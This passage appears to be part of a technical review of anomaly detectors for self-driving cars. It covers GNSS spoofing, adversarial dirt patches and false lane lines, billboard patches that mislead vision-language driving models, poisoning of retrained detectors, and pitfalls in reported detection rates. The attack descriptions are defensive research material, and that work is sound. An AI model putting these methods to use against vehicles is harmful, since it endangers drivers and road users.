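Tiling makes false lane lines harder to detect at any distance. T-GP scores each tile without information about its position in the image or the contents of neighbouring tiles. Many training tiles contain a white line, so every tile along a false line could receive a normal score, even though the line leads out of the lane. Han and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

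### Traffic signs as an easier case

Han and colleagues also tested T-GP on German traffic signs, including stop signs and keep-right signs. They cropped each image tightly around the sign. Stop signs have the same shape, colours and lettering, so normal images of them vary little. Road tiles vary much more, because they can contain asphalt, sky, trees or other vehicles.

The results fit this difference. On stop signs with adversarial posters attached, the jointly trained version of T-GP reached an AUC of 91.48 percent. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that corresponds to a recall of about 35 percent at a 1 percent false-positive rate. This is far better than the estimate for lane patches, but the detector would still miss most attacks at that threshold.

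Han and colleagues also tested a boundary attack, which alters the image of a sign using only the classifier's output. The test had 270 normal stop signs but only 20 attacked ones. With so few attacks, a measured AUC of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so small differences between detectors mean little.

The paper also presents S-GP, a larger model with the same training objective that analyses an image in small regions and gradually merges them. S-GP outperformed T-GP on traffic signs but did worse on lane patches, so success on cropped signs is a poor basis for choosing a detector for road-surface patterns.

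A sign detector also has the advantage that other software has already found and cropped the sign, whereas a patch can lie anywhere on the road. Scoring only the tiles that show the lane ahead would remove some irrelevant variation, such as trees and sky, but the road surface also varies.

### Whether adversarial patterns look unlike a road

Repairs are the hardest case because the dirty road patch is made to look like a repair. A one-class detector trained on few repairs will probably flag genuine repairs along with the patch, while a detector trained on many stained repairs may accept both. High recall in a test without genuine repairs could therefore mean that the detector is detecting repairs rather than attacks.

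Shadows can change a road's appearance more than the patch does. If a tree's shadow halves the brightness of sunlit asphalt from 0.5 to 0.25, the change is larger than the patch's maximum of about 0.2. Shadows from a row of trees can cover the whole lane. Tar lines, the dark strips that seal cracks, add winding shapes with sharp edges.

Shadows and tar lines darken the road, whereas the stains on the patch brighten its background. A designer who knew about this attack could use that difference to detect it. But a one-class detector has no attack examples to teach it that brightening matters more than darkening, and the difference might not hold for another attack.

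Worn paint is closer to the dirty patch because it leaves pale fragments on dark asphalt. These fragments can be brighter than the patch's stains, which must stay darker than the lane lines. An alarm that is wrong about the cause may still be useful, because the car should not rely on an unclear lane.

Han and colleagues don't report separate results for images with repairs, shadows, tar lines or worn paint, so their test can't show how often these features cause false alarms, or whether T-GP can distinguish them from a patch as faint as the one Sato and colleagues designed.

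The harm a patch does also depends on the lane detector. Sato and colleagues designed patches against three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection network. At least 90 percent of the attacks succeeded against the version they were designed for, but on average only 63 percent succeeded against another version. The same patch can therefore be dangerous to one car and harmless to another. An anomaly detector that scores only the image cannot distinguish the two cases, because the patch looks the same to both cameras.

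### Measuring the effect on the lane detector

One defence is to filter each image before it reaches the lane detector. Sato and colleagues tried five filters, including compression, blurring, added noise and an autoencoder. When they kept the filters weak enough not to affect normal driving, 99 to 100 percent of the attacks still succeeded. They suggest that such filters mainly disrupt changes too small for people to notice, but the stains on the patch are visible.

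Xu, Ju and Wagner's defence uses a convolutional network to detect attacks on lane detection. According to Han and colleagues, it needs prior knowledge of abnormal data, so it is not a one-class detector and may miss unfamiliar attacks.

Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, use the lane detector's own uncertainty to recognise adversarial patterns. They found that the confidence score OpenPilot already computes for each lane line stayed fairly stable in normal driving but fell sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch.

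In the original software, this drop in lane-line confidence did not protect the car. OpenPilot combines the two lane lines with a separately predicted path, weighting each by its confidence. As confidence in the lines fell, the software relied more on the predicted path, which the patch also pulled to one side.

Jiao and colleagues treat a low confidence score as an alarm and then estimate how far each point on the lane lines might be from its true position. Part of this uncertainty is the spread that the network predicts for its own output. To estimate the rest, they run the network 20 times with a random selection of its units switched off and measure how much the results differ:

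model variance = (1 / T) × Σ (μₜ − μ̄)²

Here T is the number of runs, μₜ is the position of a lane point in one run, and μ̄ is its average position over all runs. The total variance is the variance between runs plus the variance that the network predicts. For example, if the two sources have standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3 metres, the combined standard deviation is √(0.4² + 0.3²), or 0.5 metres.

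The software moves the estimated lane lines inward by this amount and gives more weight to the line with less uncertainty. It can also reuse the most confident lane estimate from the previous 0.35 seconds, and it brakes while confidence remains low. In simulation, dirty patches moved the vehicle 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways with the original system but only 0.1 to 0.4 metres with the modified one, a reduction of 55 to 91 percent.

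This method needs no attack images for training, and it responds to the patch's effect instead of its appearance. However, Jiao and colleagues tested only the dirty road patch and reported no false-alarm rate. Faded markings or a confusing shadow might also lower the confidence score and cause unnecessary braking. A drawn lane line might go undetected, because the network could assign high confidence to a clear line in the wrong place.

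An independent source of lane information could help with both kinds of attack. Sato and colleagues suggest comparing the camera's result with lane markings measured by lidar or stored in a detailed map. Neither stains nor false lines change the map. Lidar is less certain to help against a false line, because it measures reflections from the road and may detect the line if it is made with real paint.

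A map comparison requires an accurate vehicle position, and ordinary errors in localization or lane detection can also cause a mismatch. The lane check that Shen, Luo and colleagues developed against spoofing allowed a disagreement of 0.6 metres. On a local road, a shift of only 0.285 metres takes a centred car to the edge of its lane, so a check with that tolerance could miss a dangerous error. Also comparing the lane's direction and curvature might reveal the attack earlier.

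### Recent patch detectors

Several recent patch detectors use clean images to decide what is unusual, but they protect image classifiers and object detectors rather than lane detectors. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) describes two of them, Jedi and Z-Mask. Jedi searches for areas of high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and sets its threshold from both clean images and the image it is checking. Z-Mask uses clean images to determine when a network's internal responses, called activations, are unusually strong.

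Neither Jedi nor Z-Mask is a one-class detector in the strict sense. Jedi needs settings that its designers choose by experiment, and Z-Mask passes its measurements through two more neural networks. Their principles may not suit roads well. Gravel and the shadows of leaves can have high entropy, while the faint stains on an adversarial dirty patch may not.

SpaNN trains on both clean and attacked images. It applies many thresholds to the activations in the first layer of the network it protects. At each threshold, it keeps the strongest activations, groups those that lie close together, and records the number and spread of the groups. A small classifier then tells clean images from patched ones by how these measurements change from one threshold to the next. Byrd Victorica and colleagues report an accuracy of at least 86 percent for object detection and 97 percent for image classification.

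Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, examined how well detectors trained on labelled patches recognise new ones. They added ten patches to images from ImageNet and COCO, two general photograph collections. They trained each classifier on clean images and images with a single patch, then tested it on the same patch or on the other nine.

The best classifiers using image features from VGG16, a convolutional network, were about 99 percent accurate on familiar patches, but features from a vision transformer worked better on new patches. A detector chosen for its score on familiar patches could therefore be the weaker one against an unfamiliar attack. The study's photographs also don't show how well these detectors would work on road surfaces, where stains and repairs can resemble a patch.

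Newer driving systems may also be vulnerable to patterns beside the road. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that use vision-language models to choose driving actions. They placed adversarial patches on a billboard and a bus shelter in a simulator. With the patches in view, the systems recommended the unsafe action chosen by the attacker in 73.5 to 76 percent of images, compared with 4 to 6 percent without them. The errors typically lasted for six to eight consecutive images, taken half a second apart.

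A detector that checks only the road surface would miss these roadside patches. Extending it to the roadside would be difficult because advertisements vary widely and are designed to stand out. A one-class detector would therefore have to accept almost any billboard image as normal.

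## What a reported detection rate does and does not show

Published detection rates for spoofing and adversarial patterns range from 68.6 to 100 percent, but the studies used different attacks, data and measures. In the table, stop spoofing means GNSS shows a stationary car as moving. The column on attack labels shows whether the designers used known attacks to build the detector.

| Attack | Study | Data | How the researchers made the attack | Attack labels | Measure | Result |
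|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt spoofing | Han and colleagues, 2021 | Apollo driving in a simulator | Simulated | None | Detection delay | 0.07 seconds or less |
| Abrupt spoofing | Filippou and colleagues, 2023 | Driving simulator | Simulated constant offset | For tuning | Recall; false-positive rate | 99.3%; 2.4% |
| Abrupt spoofing | Abrar and colleagues, 2024 | Small rover outdoors | Real radio signals | For training | Average F1 | 94.4% |
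| Gradual spoofing | *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN*, 2025 | Recorded drives in California | Edited coordinates | None | Recall; false-positive rate | 100%; 0.8% |
| Gradual spoofing | Sabir and colleagues, September 2026 | The same rover's recordings | Real radio signals | For training and tuning | AUC; recall; false-positive rate | 0.993; 84.8%; 0.3% |
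| Wrong-turn spoofing | Aldeen and colleagues, 2026 | Recorded drives in Alabama | Edited coordinates | None | Turns caught | 10 of 10 |
| Stop spoofing | Aldeen and colleagues, 2026 | Recorded drives in Alabama | Edited coordinates | None | Windows caught | 20 of 20 |
| Road patches | Han and colleagues, 2022 | Photographs of US highways | Pasted into the images | None | AUC or accuracy | 68.6% |
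| Altered signs | Han and colleagues, 2022 | Photographs of German stop signs | Added to the images | None | AUC | 91.5% |

Very few of these rows can be compared directly. The result for the 10 wrong turns doesn't include a false-positive rate, and the 68.6 percent for road patches may be an AUC or an accuracy, so the two results don't show which attack is easier to detect. The rows for signs and patches are more comparable because the same type of network produced both, but cropped signs vary much less than roads do.

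The two rows for gradual spoofing describe very different attacks. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* shifted the position by 1.41 metres per step, until it was about 141 metres off. The study calls this gradual because every step stays below its fixed limit. But if the steps are a tenth of a second apart, as the detector's measurements are, the false position drifts at 14 metres a second, about 28 times as fast as the 5 centimetres per step in the earlier worked example.

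At least one of the study's figures for this attack must also be wrong. The study reports 98.38 percent accuracy, 100 percent recall, and 99.18 percent of normal samples passing. Accuracy is a weighted average of the other two figures, so it can't be lower than both.

The rover appears in two rows, but their results aren't directly comparable. The 94.4 percent is an average over nine combinations of training and test data, while Sabir and colleagues' figures come from one held-out part of the largest set of recordings.

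### What each measure hides

F1 depends on the share of attacked samples in the test, even if the detector's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. In one continuous rover recording that Sabir and colleagues used, attacks covered 64 percent of the samples. Their detector had a recall of 83 percent, a false-positive rate of 12.7 percent and an F1 of 87 percent. At the same recall and false-positive rate, F1 would be 75 percent if attacks covered a quarter of the samples, and 12 percent if they covered one in a hundred.

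On that recording, a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 0.78. One of the simplified networks in the study flagged every normal sample and also had an F1 of 0.78.

AUC doesn't depend on the share of attacks, but it averages over all possible thresholds, including many that produce far too many false alarms. The detector with the 12.7 percent false-positive rate had an AUC of 0.92 on the same recording. Researchers may calculate AUC in different ways. In the study of edited California drives, the AUC for stop spoofing is almost exactly the average of recall and the share of normal samples that raise no alarm. This suggests that the calculation used yes-or-no alarms at a single threshold, in which case the AUC adds nothing to the other two figures.

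A detector can achieve higher recall and a shorter detection delay just by raising more alarms. In one experiment, Sabir and colleagues removed every input except an indicator of whether a residual was available. The network then flagged 98 percent of normal samples. It also caught every attack in that test, with a mean delay of 3.5 seconds, the same as the complete detector.

### From a false-positive rate to alarms per hour

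T-GP, the detector that Han and colleagues applied to motion data, makes about 85 decisions a second, or 306,000 an hour. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it would wrongly flag about 3,060 windows in an hour of normal driving.

There are fewer separate alarms than flagged windows because the windows overlap. Each window shares nine of its ten messages with the next, so a single odd message can affect ten windows in a row. If every disturbance flagged ten windows, the driver would get 306 false alarms an hour, or one every 12 seconds. If every disturbance lasted a second and flagged all the windows it touched, there would be about 33 an hour. The false-positive rate is 1 percent in both cases, so a study needs to count separate alarms as well as flagged windows.

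Overlap between windows also weakens the common rule of sounding the alarm only after two flagged windows in a row. If false flags were independent, this rule would cut a 1 percent false-alarm rate to 0.01 percent. But if nine in ten falsely flagged windows are followed by another, the rate falls only to about 0.9 percent.

Overlapping windows make a test look larger than it is. Han and colleagues' 90 seconds of normal test driving yield thousands of windows, but fewer than 800 that share no messages. Even if a detector raised no false alarm in that time, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 120 an hour, by the usual 95 percent limit of three divided by the time observed. A designer needs about 300 hours of normal driving without a false alarm to show that they occur less than once in 100 hours.

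Calculating the rate from a bell curve can't replace those hours. The adaptive detector in the California study raises an alarm when an error lies more than five standard deviations from the average. If errors followed a bell curve, that would happen about once in 1.7 million samples. In the test of gradual spoofing, it happened on about one normal sample in 120. Some of these alarms may be side effects of the edited attacks, for example when the position jumps back afterwards. But large errors are probably also much more common in real driving than they would be under a bell curve.

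For road images, the number of tiles matters more than the overlap of windows. If each of 100 tiles has a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and the tiles are independent, the rate for the whole image is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent

Correlation between neighbouring tiles lowers the false-positive rate for whole images, because many of the false positives fall in the same image. If all 100 tiles always agreed, the rate for whole images would be 0.1 percent. Whatever the correlation, that rate can't exceed 10 percent, 100 times the rate for one tile. At 20 images a second, a rate of 9.5 percent means an average of nearly two flagged images a second, although a single stain that stays in view for a second may cause 20 of the flagged images.

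Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm every 100 hours and an attacker targets the average car once every 10,000 hours. Drivers would get 100 false alarms for every real attack, and might well learn to ignore the alarms.

### Counting attacks instead of samples

Recall normally counts individual samples. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) contrasts this with event-level scoring, which treats each continuous anomaly as one event that the detector either catches or misses. For a car, event-level recall matters more, because the first alarm triggers the response and later alarms add little.

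The detector that missed one of four attacks in Sabir and colleagues' test at a second location had an AUC of 0.99 there. They trained the network five times from different random starting points, and every version failed to confirm one of the four attacks, so the failure was not an accident of one training run. But all five versions faced the same four attacks, so the test provides very little evidence about other attacks. Catching three out of four is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 19 to 99 percent.

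Missing a short attack completely may barely lower the AUC. There were 1,706 attacked samples at that location. Suppose 17 of them came from a short attack, and the detector scored all 17 as more normal than any normal sample. If it ranked everything else perfectly, the AUC would still be 0.99.

According to *DQE* (2026), most scores for time series (data recorded in sequence) have the same bias and favour a detector that covers much of a single anomaly over one that briefly detects every anomaly.

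When attacks are long, a detector can also raise the alarm late and still have high recall. Abrar and colleagues spoofed the rover for 300 seconds in each attack round and recorded one sample a second. In the round they plotted, the large position errors ended after about 35 seconds, and the rover stood still without satellite reception. A detector that missed the first 30 seconds of every round could have a recall of 90 percent, although those seconds matter most for safety.

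Point adjustment, long the standard way to score anomaly detectors on time series, overstates performance. It counts every sample in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. Suppose a test has 900 normal samples and one attack of 100 samples, and a detector flags 5 percent of all samples at random. It will flag about 5 attacked samples and 45 normal ones, for an F1 of about 7 percent. But it has a 99.4 percent chance of flagging at least one attacked sample, in which case point adjustment counts all 100 as detected and F1 rises to about 82 percent.

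Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, found that random scores reached an F1 of 0.891 on artificial data with point adjustment. Sabir and colleagues scored individual samples without point adjustment, so comparing a point-adjusted F1 with theirs would be misleading.

Plain event-level scoring is also flawed, because an alarm that never switches off detects every event. The *Taxonomy* describes a score that avoids this by combining event-level recall with sample-level precision. For a car, separate figures for event-level recall and false alarms per hour are easier to interpret than a combined score.

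### Whether the alarm comes before the car leaves its lane

A short detection delay is useful only if it is shorter than the time the attack needs. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) notes that most measures struggle to take delay into account. For lane keeping, the relevant quantity is

time to spare = time to the lane edge − detection delay − response time

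In Sato and colleagues' highway case, a centred car reaches the edge of its lane after moving 0.735 metres sideways. If an attack moves the car at 0.2 metres a second, it gets there in about 3.7 seconds. A detector with a delay of 3.5 seconds would leave the driver about 0.2 seconds to react, but the average driver needs about 2.5 seconds.

Sabir and colleagues reported mean detection delays of 3.5, 19 and 35 seconds on their three sets of recordings. Even if the car responded instantly to detection, it would stay short of the edge only if it moved sideways more slowly than about 21, 4 and 2 centimetres a second respectively. On the narrower local road, where the edge is 0.285 metres away, the limits would be about 8, 1.5 and 0.8 centimetres a second.

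This comparison is rough because the delays come from a small rover moving at walking pace, and the recordings don't show when a car would have left its lane. The averages also leave out attacks that the detector never caught, so the 19-second average at the second location excludes the missed attack there, which was the worst result.

FusionRipper succeeded in less than 35 seconds on average, so a detector with a 35-second delay would often raise its alarm after the car had left the lane.

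### Faults that make results look better

Designers can make a detector look better by using the same attacks to choose its threshold and to test it. Abrar and colleagues chose their threshold by plotting their neural network's scores on a recording that they also used to measure detection delay. They report that the network missed 0.12 percent of attacked samples at that threshold. In their main experiment, the same type of network missed 4 to 5 percent of the attacked samples in that recording. They don't explain the gap, but the lower figure is not a fair estimate of the miss rate for a new attack.

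Overlapping windows cause another problem if a designer divides them at random between training and test data. A test window may then share nine of its ten messages with a training window. For a one-class detector, this makes the normal test windows too similar to the training data, so the measured false-positive rate is too low. Dividing the data by journey before cutting it into windows prevents this.

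Aldeen and colleagues cut 100 video clips into about 1,000 overlapping windows and divided these between training and an internal test. If neighbouring windows ended up in both sets, the internal test would be too easy. This overlap could not have inflated their reported results, because those come from separate drives with a different camera in another country.

Even data divided by journey can contain shortcuts. Most of Abrar and colleagues' normal and attacked recordings come from separate sessions, and their classifiers' inputs include latitude and longitude. A classifier could therefore learn to recognise a session, or the false location that the spoofer broadcast, instead of signs of spoofing that would apply elsewhere. For this reason, Sabir and colleagues excluded absolute coordinates, dates and times from their detector's inputs.

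Sabir and colleagues also retested several of the earlier classifiers, keeping samples from the same drive segment together. The random forest's false-positive rate averaged 67 percent over three test sets and reached 100 percent on the worst. Abrar and colleagues' random forest, trained on the largest set of recordings, had an F1 of 94 to 97 percent on all three test sets.

Randomly splitting the data can't fully explain this difference, because Abrar and colleagues' random forest also did well on recordings from a location it had not trained on. Sabir and colleagues had to reconstruct the inputs, chose their own settings, and were testing competitors to their own detector. The retest shows how much the results can change when another team repeats the work.

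Reporting only the best of several attempts inflates scores as well. Lyu tested random detectors on 250 time series, each with a single anomaly. One random attempt came within 10 percent of the best real detector's AUC on 4 percent of the series. The best of 41 random attempts did so on 60 percent. A single anomaly behaves almost like a single sample, so the AUC varies widely by chance, and enough attempts will produce a high one.

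The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, was much harder to inflate, with an increase from 2 to 8 percent of the series. When scores are random, this area stays close to the share of anomalous samples, which was typically about 0.3 percent in Lyu's main data. The protection is weaker where attacks are common. In the rover recording, where 64 percent of samples were attacked, random scores would give an area of about 0.64.

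Reporting the average over several training runs makes lucky results easier to spot. In Sabir and colleagues' main test, the false-positive rate was 0.27 percent in the run they highlighted but averaged 0.66 percent over five runs. The average is still low, but it means more than twice as many false alarms as in the highlighted run.

More training runs can't make up for a small number of attacks. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one attack in 20, researchers would have to test it on 59 independent attacks, and it would have to catch them all. Hundreds of windows from a few attacks don't meet that standard, because windows from the same attack aren't independent.

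### Attacks added to recorded drives

When researchers edit the GNSS coordinates in a recorded drive, the car never reacts to the attack, so its steering, acceleration and camera images remain those of the original drive. How this affects the reported detection rate depends on what the detector measures.

The residual is least affected, because it reflects changes in the false offset whether or not the car steers in response. A residual detector may therefore perform similarly in a live test if hard steering doesn't increase the sensor errors and the receiver's output under spoofing resembles the edited data.

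A detector that judges only the reported track can look much better on a recording than on the road. Suppose the false position drifts left during a recorded drive on a straight road, so that the reported track visibly leaves the lane. In a live attack, the car would steer to compensate, and the reported track would stay near the centre of the lane, with no visible drift for the detector to find.

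T-GP has the reverse problem because it relies on detecting the jolt in the car's motion, which an edited recording doesn't contain. Han and colleagues avoided this by letting Apollo drive in a simulator, where the software responded to each attack. However, they labelled only the start of each attack as abnormal, so the recall they report doesn't show whether the alarm would continue or return later.

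Tests that paste patches into separate photographs have a similar limitation. The car doesn't approach the patch or move sideways because of it, so these tests can't show whether the detector would recognise the patch in time.

Abrar and colleagues used real counterfeit signals and a vehicle that reacted to them, but the vehicle was a small rover and the attacks were obvious. None of the spoofing studies in the table tested a full-size car that steered by counterfeit signals.

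### What a convincing evaluation would contain

The designers would first fix the model, its settings and the threshold using only normal data. They would then record at least 300 hours of normal driving on other days and routes, and count distinct false alarms per hour. The drives should include tunnels, streets between tall buildings, emergency braking, road repairs, worn markings and strong shadows. The designers should report a false-alarm rate for each condition, because an average over mostly easy motorway driving could hide the fact that a detector fails whenever the road is wet or newly repaired.

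The attacks would come next, with at least 59 independent attempts for each type if the designers want to claim a miss rate below 5 percent. For spoofing, the attempts should range from sudden jumps to the slowest drift that can still take the car out of its lane. For road patterns, they should include faint stains and false lane lines, and researchers should first confirm that each pattern misleads the lane detector. Some attempts should come from attackers who know how the anomaly detector works.

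Testing can reasonably begin in a simulator where the car reacts, but the final tests need a full-size car on a closed track, real radio signals with official permission, and printed patches on the road surface. For every attack, including those the detector missed, the researchers would report whether the alarm sounded, how long it took if it did, and how far the car was from the lane centre when it sounded and after the response ended. They would not leave missed attacks out of the results by reporting only an average delay.

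The designers should test simple alternatives on the same drives and attacks, with thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms per hour. Comparing a neural network with a fixed limit on the residual and a cumulative sum would show whether it is worth its extra complexity. The designers should also test random scores, because a faulty measure can rate them highly. They should publish the recordings, the code and the results of every training run so that another team can repeat the evaluation without reconstructing the detector's inputs.

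## When normal driving itself changes

A detector that works well in one place and season can fail in another because normal driving no longer matches what it learned in training. Rain blurs the camera image, and resurfacing turns a pale road black. When the satellite position returns after a tunnel, it may differ from the position the car tracked in the tunnel.

*GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons* (2026) distinguishes two ways that tall buildings disturb satellite signals. In multipath reception, the receiver picks up the direct signal along with its reflections. In non-line-of-sight reception, a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver tracks only a reflection, which travels further and so makes the satellite seem further away than it is. Multipath errors can change rapidly as the car moves, which may look like a movement the car did not make.

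The car also changes as its tyres wear. Worn tyres turn more often per kilometre, so the wheel sensors overstate the speed. At 15 metres a second, a 2 percent error adds 0.03 metres to the forward residual every tenth of a second. This exceeds the 0.025-metre tolerance in the earlier cumulative-sum example, so the same rule would soon raise an alarm if applied to forward movement.

### Why the score cannot identify the cause

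In the example worked out by hand, a residual of (0.4, 0.1) metres scored 17. It would score 17 whether a reflection or a spoofer produced it, because the detector calculates the score only from the residual.

The score also doesn't account for how common each cause is. If reflections on a street produce this residual a thousand times as often as spoofers do, only about one in a thousand such alarms is an attack. On an open plain with few reflections, the same score is much stronger evidence of an attack. Recordings of normal driving can show how often reflections occur, but not how often attacks do.

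Extra measurements can help, such as signal strength and Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by relative motion. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Self-supervised federated GNSS spoofing detection with opportunistic data*, note that both should differ between authentic satellites. Spoofing often makes them artificially similar. But a designer who looks for that similarity is using knowledge of attacks, which normal data do not contain.

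### Moving a detector to another place or receiver

A change of location can cause false alarms without making attacks harder to recognise. Sabir and colleagues trained their August 2026 detector on one set of rover recordings and applied it unchanged at another location, where trees partly blocked the sky. Its AUC there was 0.9999, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.86 to 12.6 percent. Four other networks in the same test had false-positive rates of 9 to 13 percent.

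With an AUC that high, some threshold would have separated nearly all the attacks from normal driving. The old threshold was wrong for the new location, and a few normal drives there might have been enough to correct it. The AUC may be inflated, though, because the normal and attacked recordings at that location came from different sessions.

The September detector by Sabir and colleagues had the opposite pattern on the same data. Its false-positive rate was 1.3 percent at the second location but 12.7 percent on a continuous drive, where the August detector had 3.2 percent. A low false-positive rate on one unfamiliar recording is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another. Both detectors learned from labelled attacks, so these results are only indirect evidence about one-class detectors.

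Changing the receiver can affect a detector more than changing the route. Liu and Papadimitratos recorded 85 drives with six Android phones at Jammertest 2024. They trained an LSTM using an older detector's estimates of the GNSS error, rather than hand-labelled attacks, as training targets. The AUC was 87.4 percent when training and testing used the same drives and 86.7 percent on drives left out of training. All the drives were around one small town, so these results don't show that the detector would work in another city.

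The detector performed poorly on phone models absent from the training data. It was also weaker on one phone model it had been trained on, which Liu and Papadimitratos suggest may be due to that phone's unusual signal-power readings and smaller dataset. A carmaker that switches to a different receiver may therefore need to collect normal data again, even if the roads stay the same.

Aldeen and colleagues provide the best evidence of transfer between regions. They tested their models on drives they had recorded in Alabama and kept out of training. The models still recognised most manoeuvres, but this result doesn't show how often the full detector would raise false alarms there.

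### How ADS-Lead adds new conditions

Fine-tuning updates a detector by continuing its training on recent normal data. This changes weights that the network also uses for older conditions, so the detector may become less accurate in those conditions.

ADS-Lead tries to avoid this through lifelong learning. Han and colleagues train T-GP, their one-class model, and then freeze its encoder, which turns an input into features. For each new batch of normal data, they train a new head, a small network that turns those features into an output, and leave the old heads unchanged. The software uses the output of one head for each input.

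The rule for choosing that head affects how many attacks the software accepts. If it accepts an input whenever any head rates it as normal, each new head can enlarge the normal region but never shrink it. If every head wrongly accepts 10 percent of attacks and their errors are independent, five heads together accept 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. The heads share an encoder, so their errors would probably overlap and the true figure would be lower.

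Han and colleagues suggest limiting the number of heads by dropping very old ones. That saves memory, but a car that updates often during the summer could lose its snow head just before winter. Freezing the encoder also limits new heads, which can't use information that the encoder discards.

ADS-Lead also uses federated learning, in which vehicles train one model together without sharing their recordings. Each vehicle calculates from its own data how the model's weights should change and sends that change to a server. The server averages the changes it has received at fixed intervals, without waiting for every vehicle, and sends back the updated model.

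In the experiment, five simulated vehicles each held a fifth of the training images. In each round, the server averaged the updates from four randomly chosen vehicles. All the images came from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging works for vehicles with different cameras or in different cities.

Han and colleagues did not test updating the model that detects satellite spoofing. They had found no difference in the motion data between normal driving scenarios, so they expected no benefit from more recordings. But those data came from a simulator with flat roads. Potholes, heavy loads and worn suspension would make real motion data more varied.

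### Results with artificial rain

Han and colleagues split the images into two batches and added random noise to the second to imitate rain. They trained a model on the first batch, then compared fine-tuning it on the second batch with adding a separate head. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning. The stop-sign values are AUCs, and the lane values may be AUCs or accuracies.

| Images | Training | Original images | Images with artificial rain |
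|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | Original only | 91.48% | 77.17% |
| Stop signs | Fine-tuned on rain | 86.28% | 80.66% |
| Lanes | Original only | 68.60% | 68.60% |
| Lanes | Fine-tuned on rain | 64.14% | 73.32% |

On stop signs, fine-tuning raised the detector's score by 3.5 percentage points in the rain but lowered it by 5.2 points on the original images. With separate heads, the detector scored about as well in the rain as the fine-tuned model, and about as well on the original images as the model trained without rain images.

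Separate heads largely solved the forgetting, but updating the detector recovered only a quarter of the 14 points it had lost in rain. Under the earlier assumption that these scores follow a bell curve, rain would cut recall at a 1 percent false-positive rate from about 35 to 10 percent, and fine-tuning would raise it to only about 14 percent.

The lane results are harder to interpret because Han and colleagues report the same starting value, 68.60 percent, for both batches. If both values are correct, the rain did not change the lane score, although it greatly reduced the stop-sign score. If one is a copying error, either the 4.7-point gain in the rain or the 4.5-point loss on the original images is wrong. Han and colleagues report that separate heads balanced the two batches here too.

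Random noise is also a weak substitute for rain because it doesn't reproduce drops on the lens, spray from a lorry or headlights reflected in a wet road. Han and colleagues attribute the limited benefit on speed-limit and keep-right signs to the small difference between the batches. They tested only one update, whereas a car in service would need many.

### When an attack enters the normal data

Han and colleagues propose that a car collect new training data while it is in its normal state. But the detector may be the car's only way to check that its state is normal. If the detector misses an attack, the car adds the attack to its training data as normal driving. A slow-drift attack is especially likely to be added this way because each step looks ordinary.

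Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far such data can move a simple one-class detector. It accepts any input within a fixed radius of the average of its training data. Every accepted input then becomes training data and shifts that average slightly. If an attacker supplies i inputs, each as harmful as the detector will accept, the largest shift, measured in radii, is

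fixed amount of training data: i / n

all past data kept: at most ln(1 + i / n)

If a detector starts with 1,000 training samples, a shift of three radii takes 3,000 inputs if it keeps a fixed amount of data, but at least 19,000 if it keeps everything. Keeping everything is safer because each new input has less influence than the last, but this also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to real changes such as a new road surface.

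Limiting the attacker's share of the data helps more. If that share is ν, the average shift in the centre can't exceed ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the data can move the centre by an average of at most 0.11 radii, or about 3 centimetres in the residual example, and one who supplies half can move it by up to a full radius. This limit assumes that the centre of the honest data stays fixed, but changing conditions move it.

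Attempts to poison neural-network detectors have had mixed results. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested an autoencoder that kept retraining on data from a water-treatment plant, and found that it resisted poisoning for all ten attacks tried. Later that year, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) reported successful poisoning on both artificial and real industrial data, by an attacker who knew the detector fully and controlled some of the sensors. The detector learned to accept a planned attack even though it retrained only on data that had raised no alarm, so excluding flagged data from training is not a sufficient safeguard.

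Even unplanned contamination can make a detector much worse. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, mixed attack samples into the normal training data of 11 detectors, again with data from a water plant. When they added random attack samples equal to 1 percent of the normal data, the F1 of an LSTM autoencoder fell from 0.88 to 0.44, and the F1 of the local outlier factor fell from 0.88 to 0.40. The local outlier factor probably suffered because it judges an input by its nearest neighbours, and a few attack samples in the training data are enough to give an attack close neighbours.

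The one-class SVM never lost more than 0.07, and the isolation forest lost almost nothing. But the isolation forest was already weak, missing 42 percent of attacks even with clean training data. Ozbek and colleagues also took the planted samples from the same attack recordings they used for testing. The large losses therefore show what happens when a missed attack is repeated, and detection of a new kind of attack might be less affected.

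Han and colleagues report no comparable test for T-GP. One percent of T-GP's motion training data would be 321 messages, or less than four seconds of driving.

### Harmful updates from other vehicles

Federated learning can spread one vehicle's problem to the rest. Suppose three uncompromised vehicles each send an update of +1 for a weight and a compromised one sends −9. The plain average is −1.5, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues acknowledge that vehicles may send malicious updates and mention rules for filtering them out, but leave the implementation to future work.

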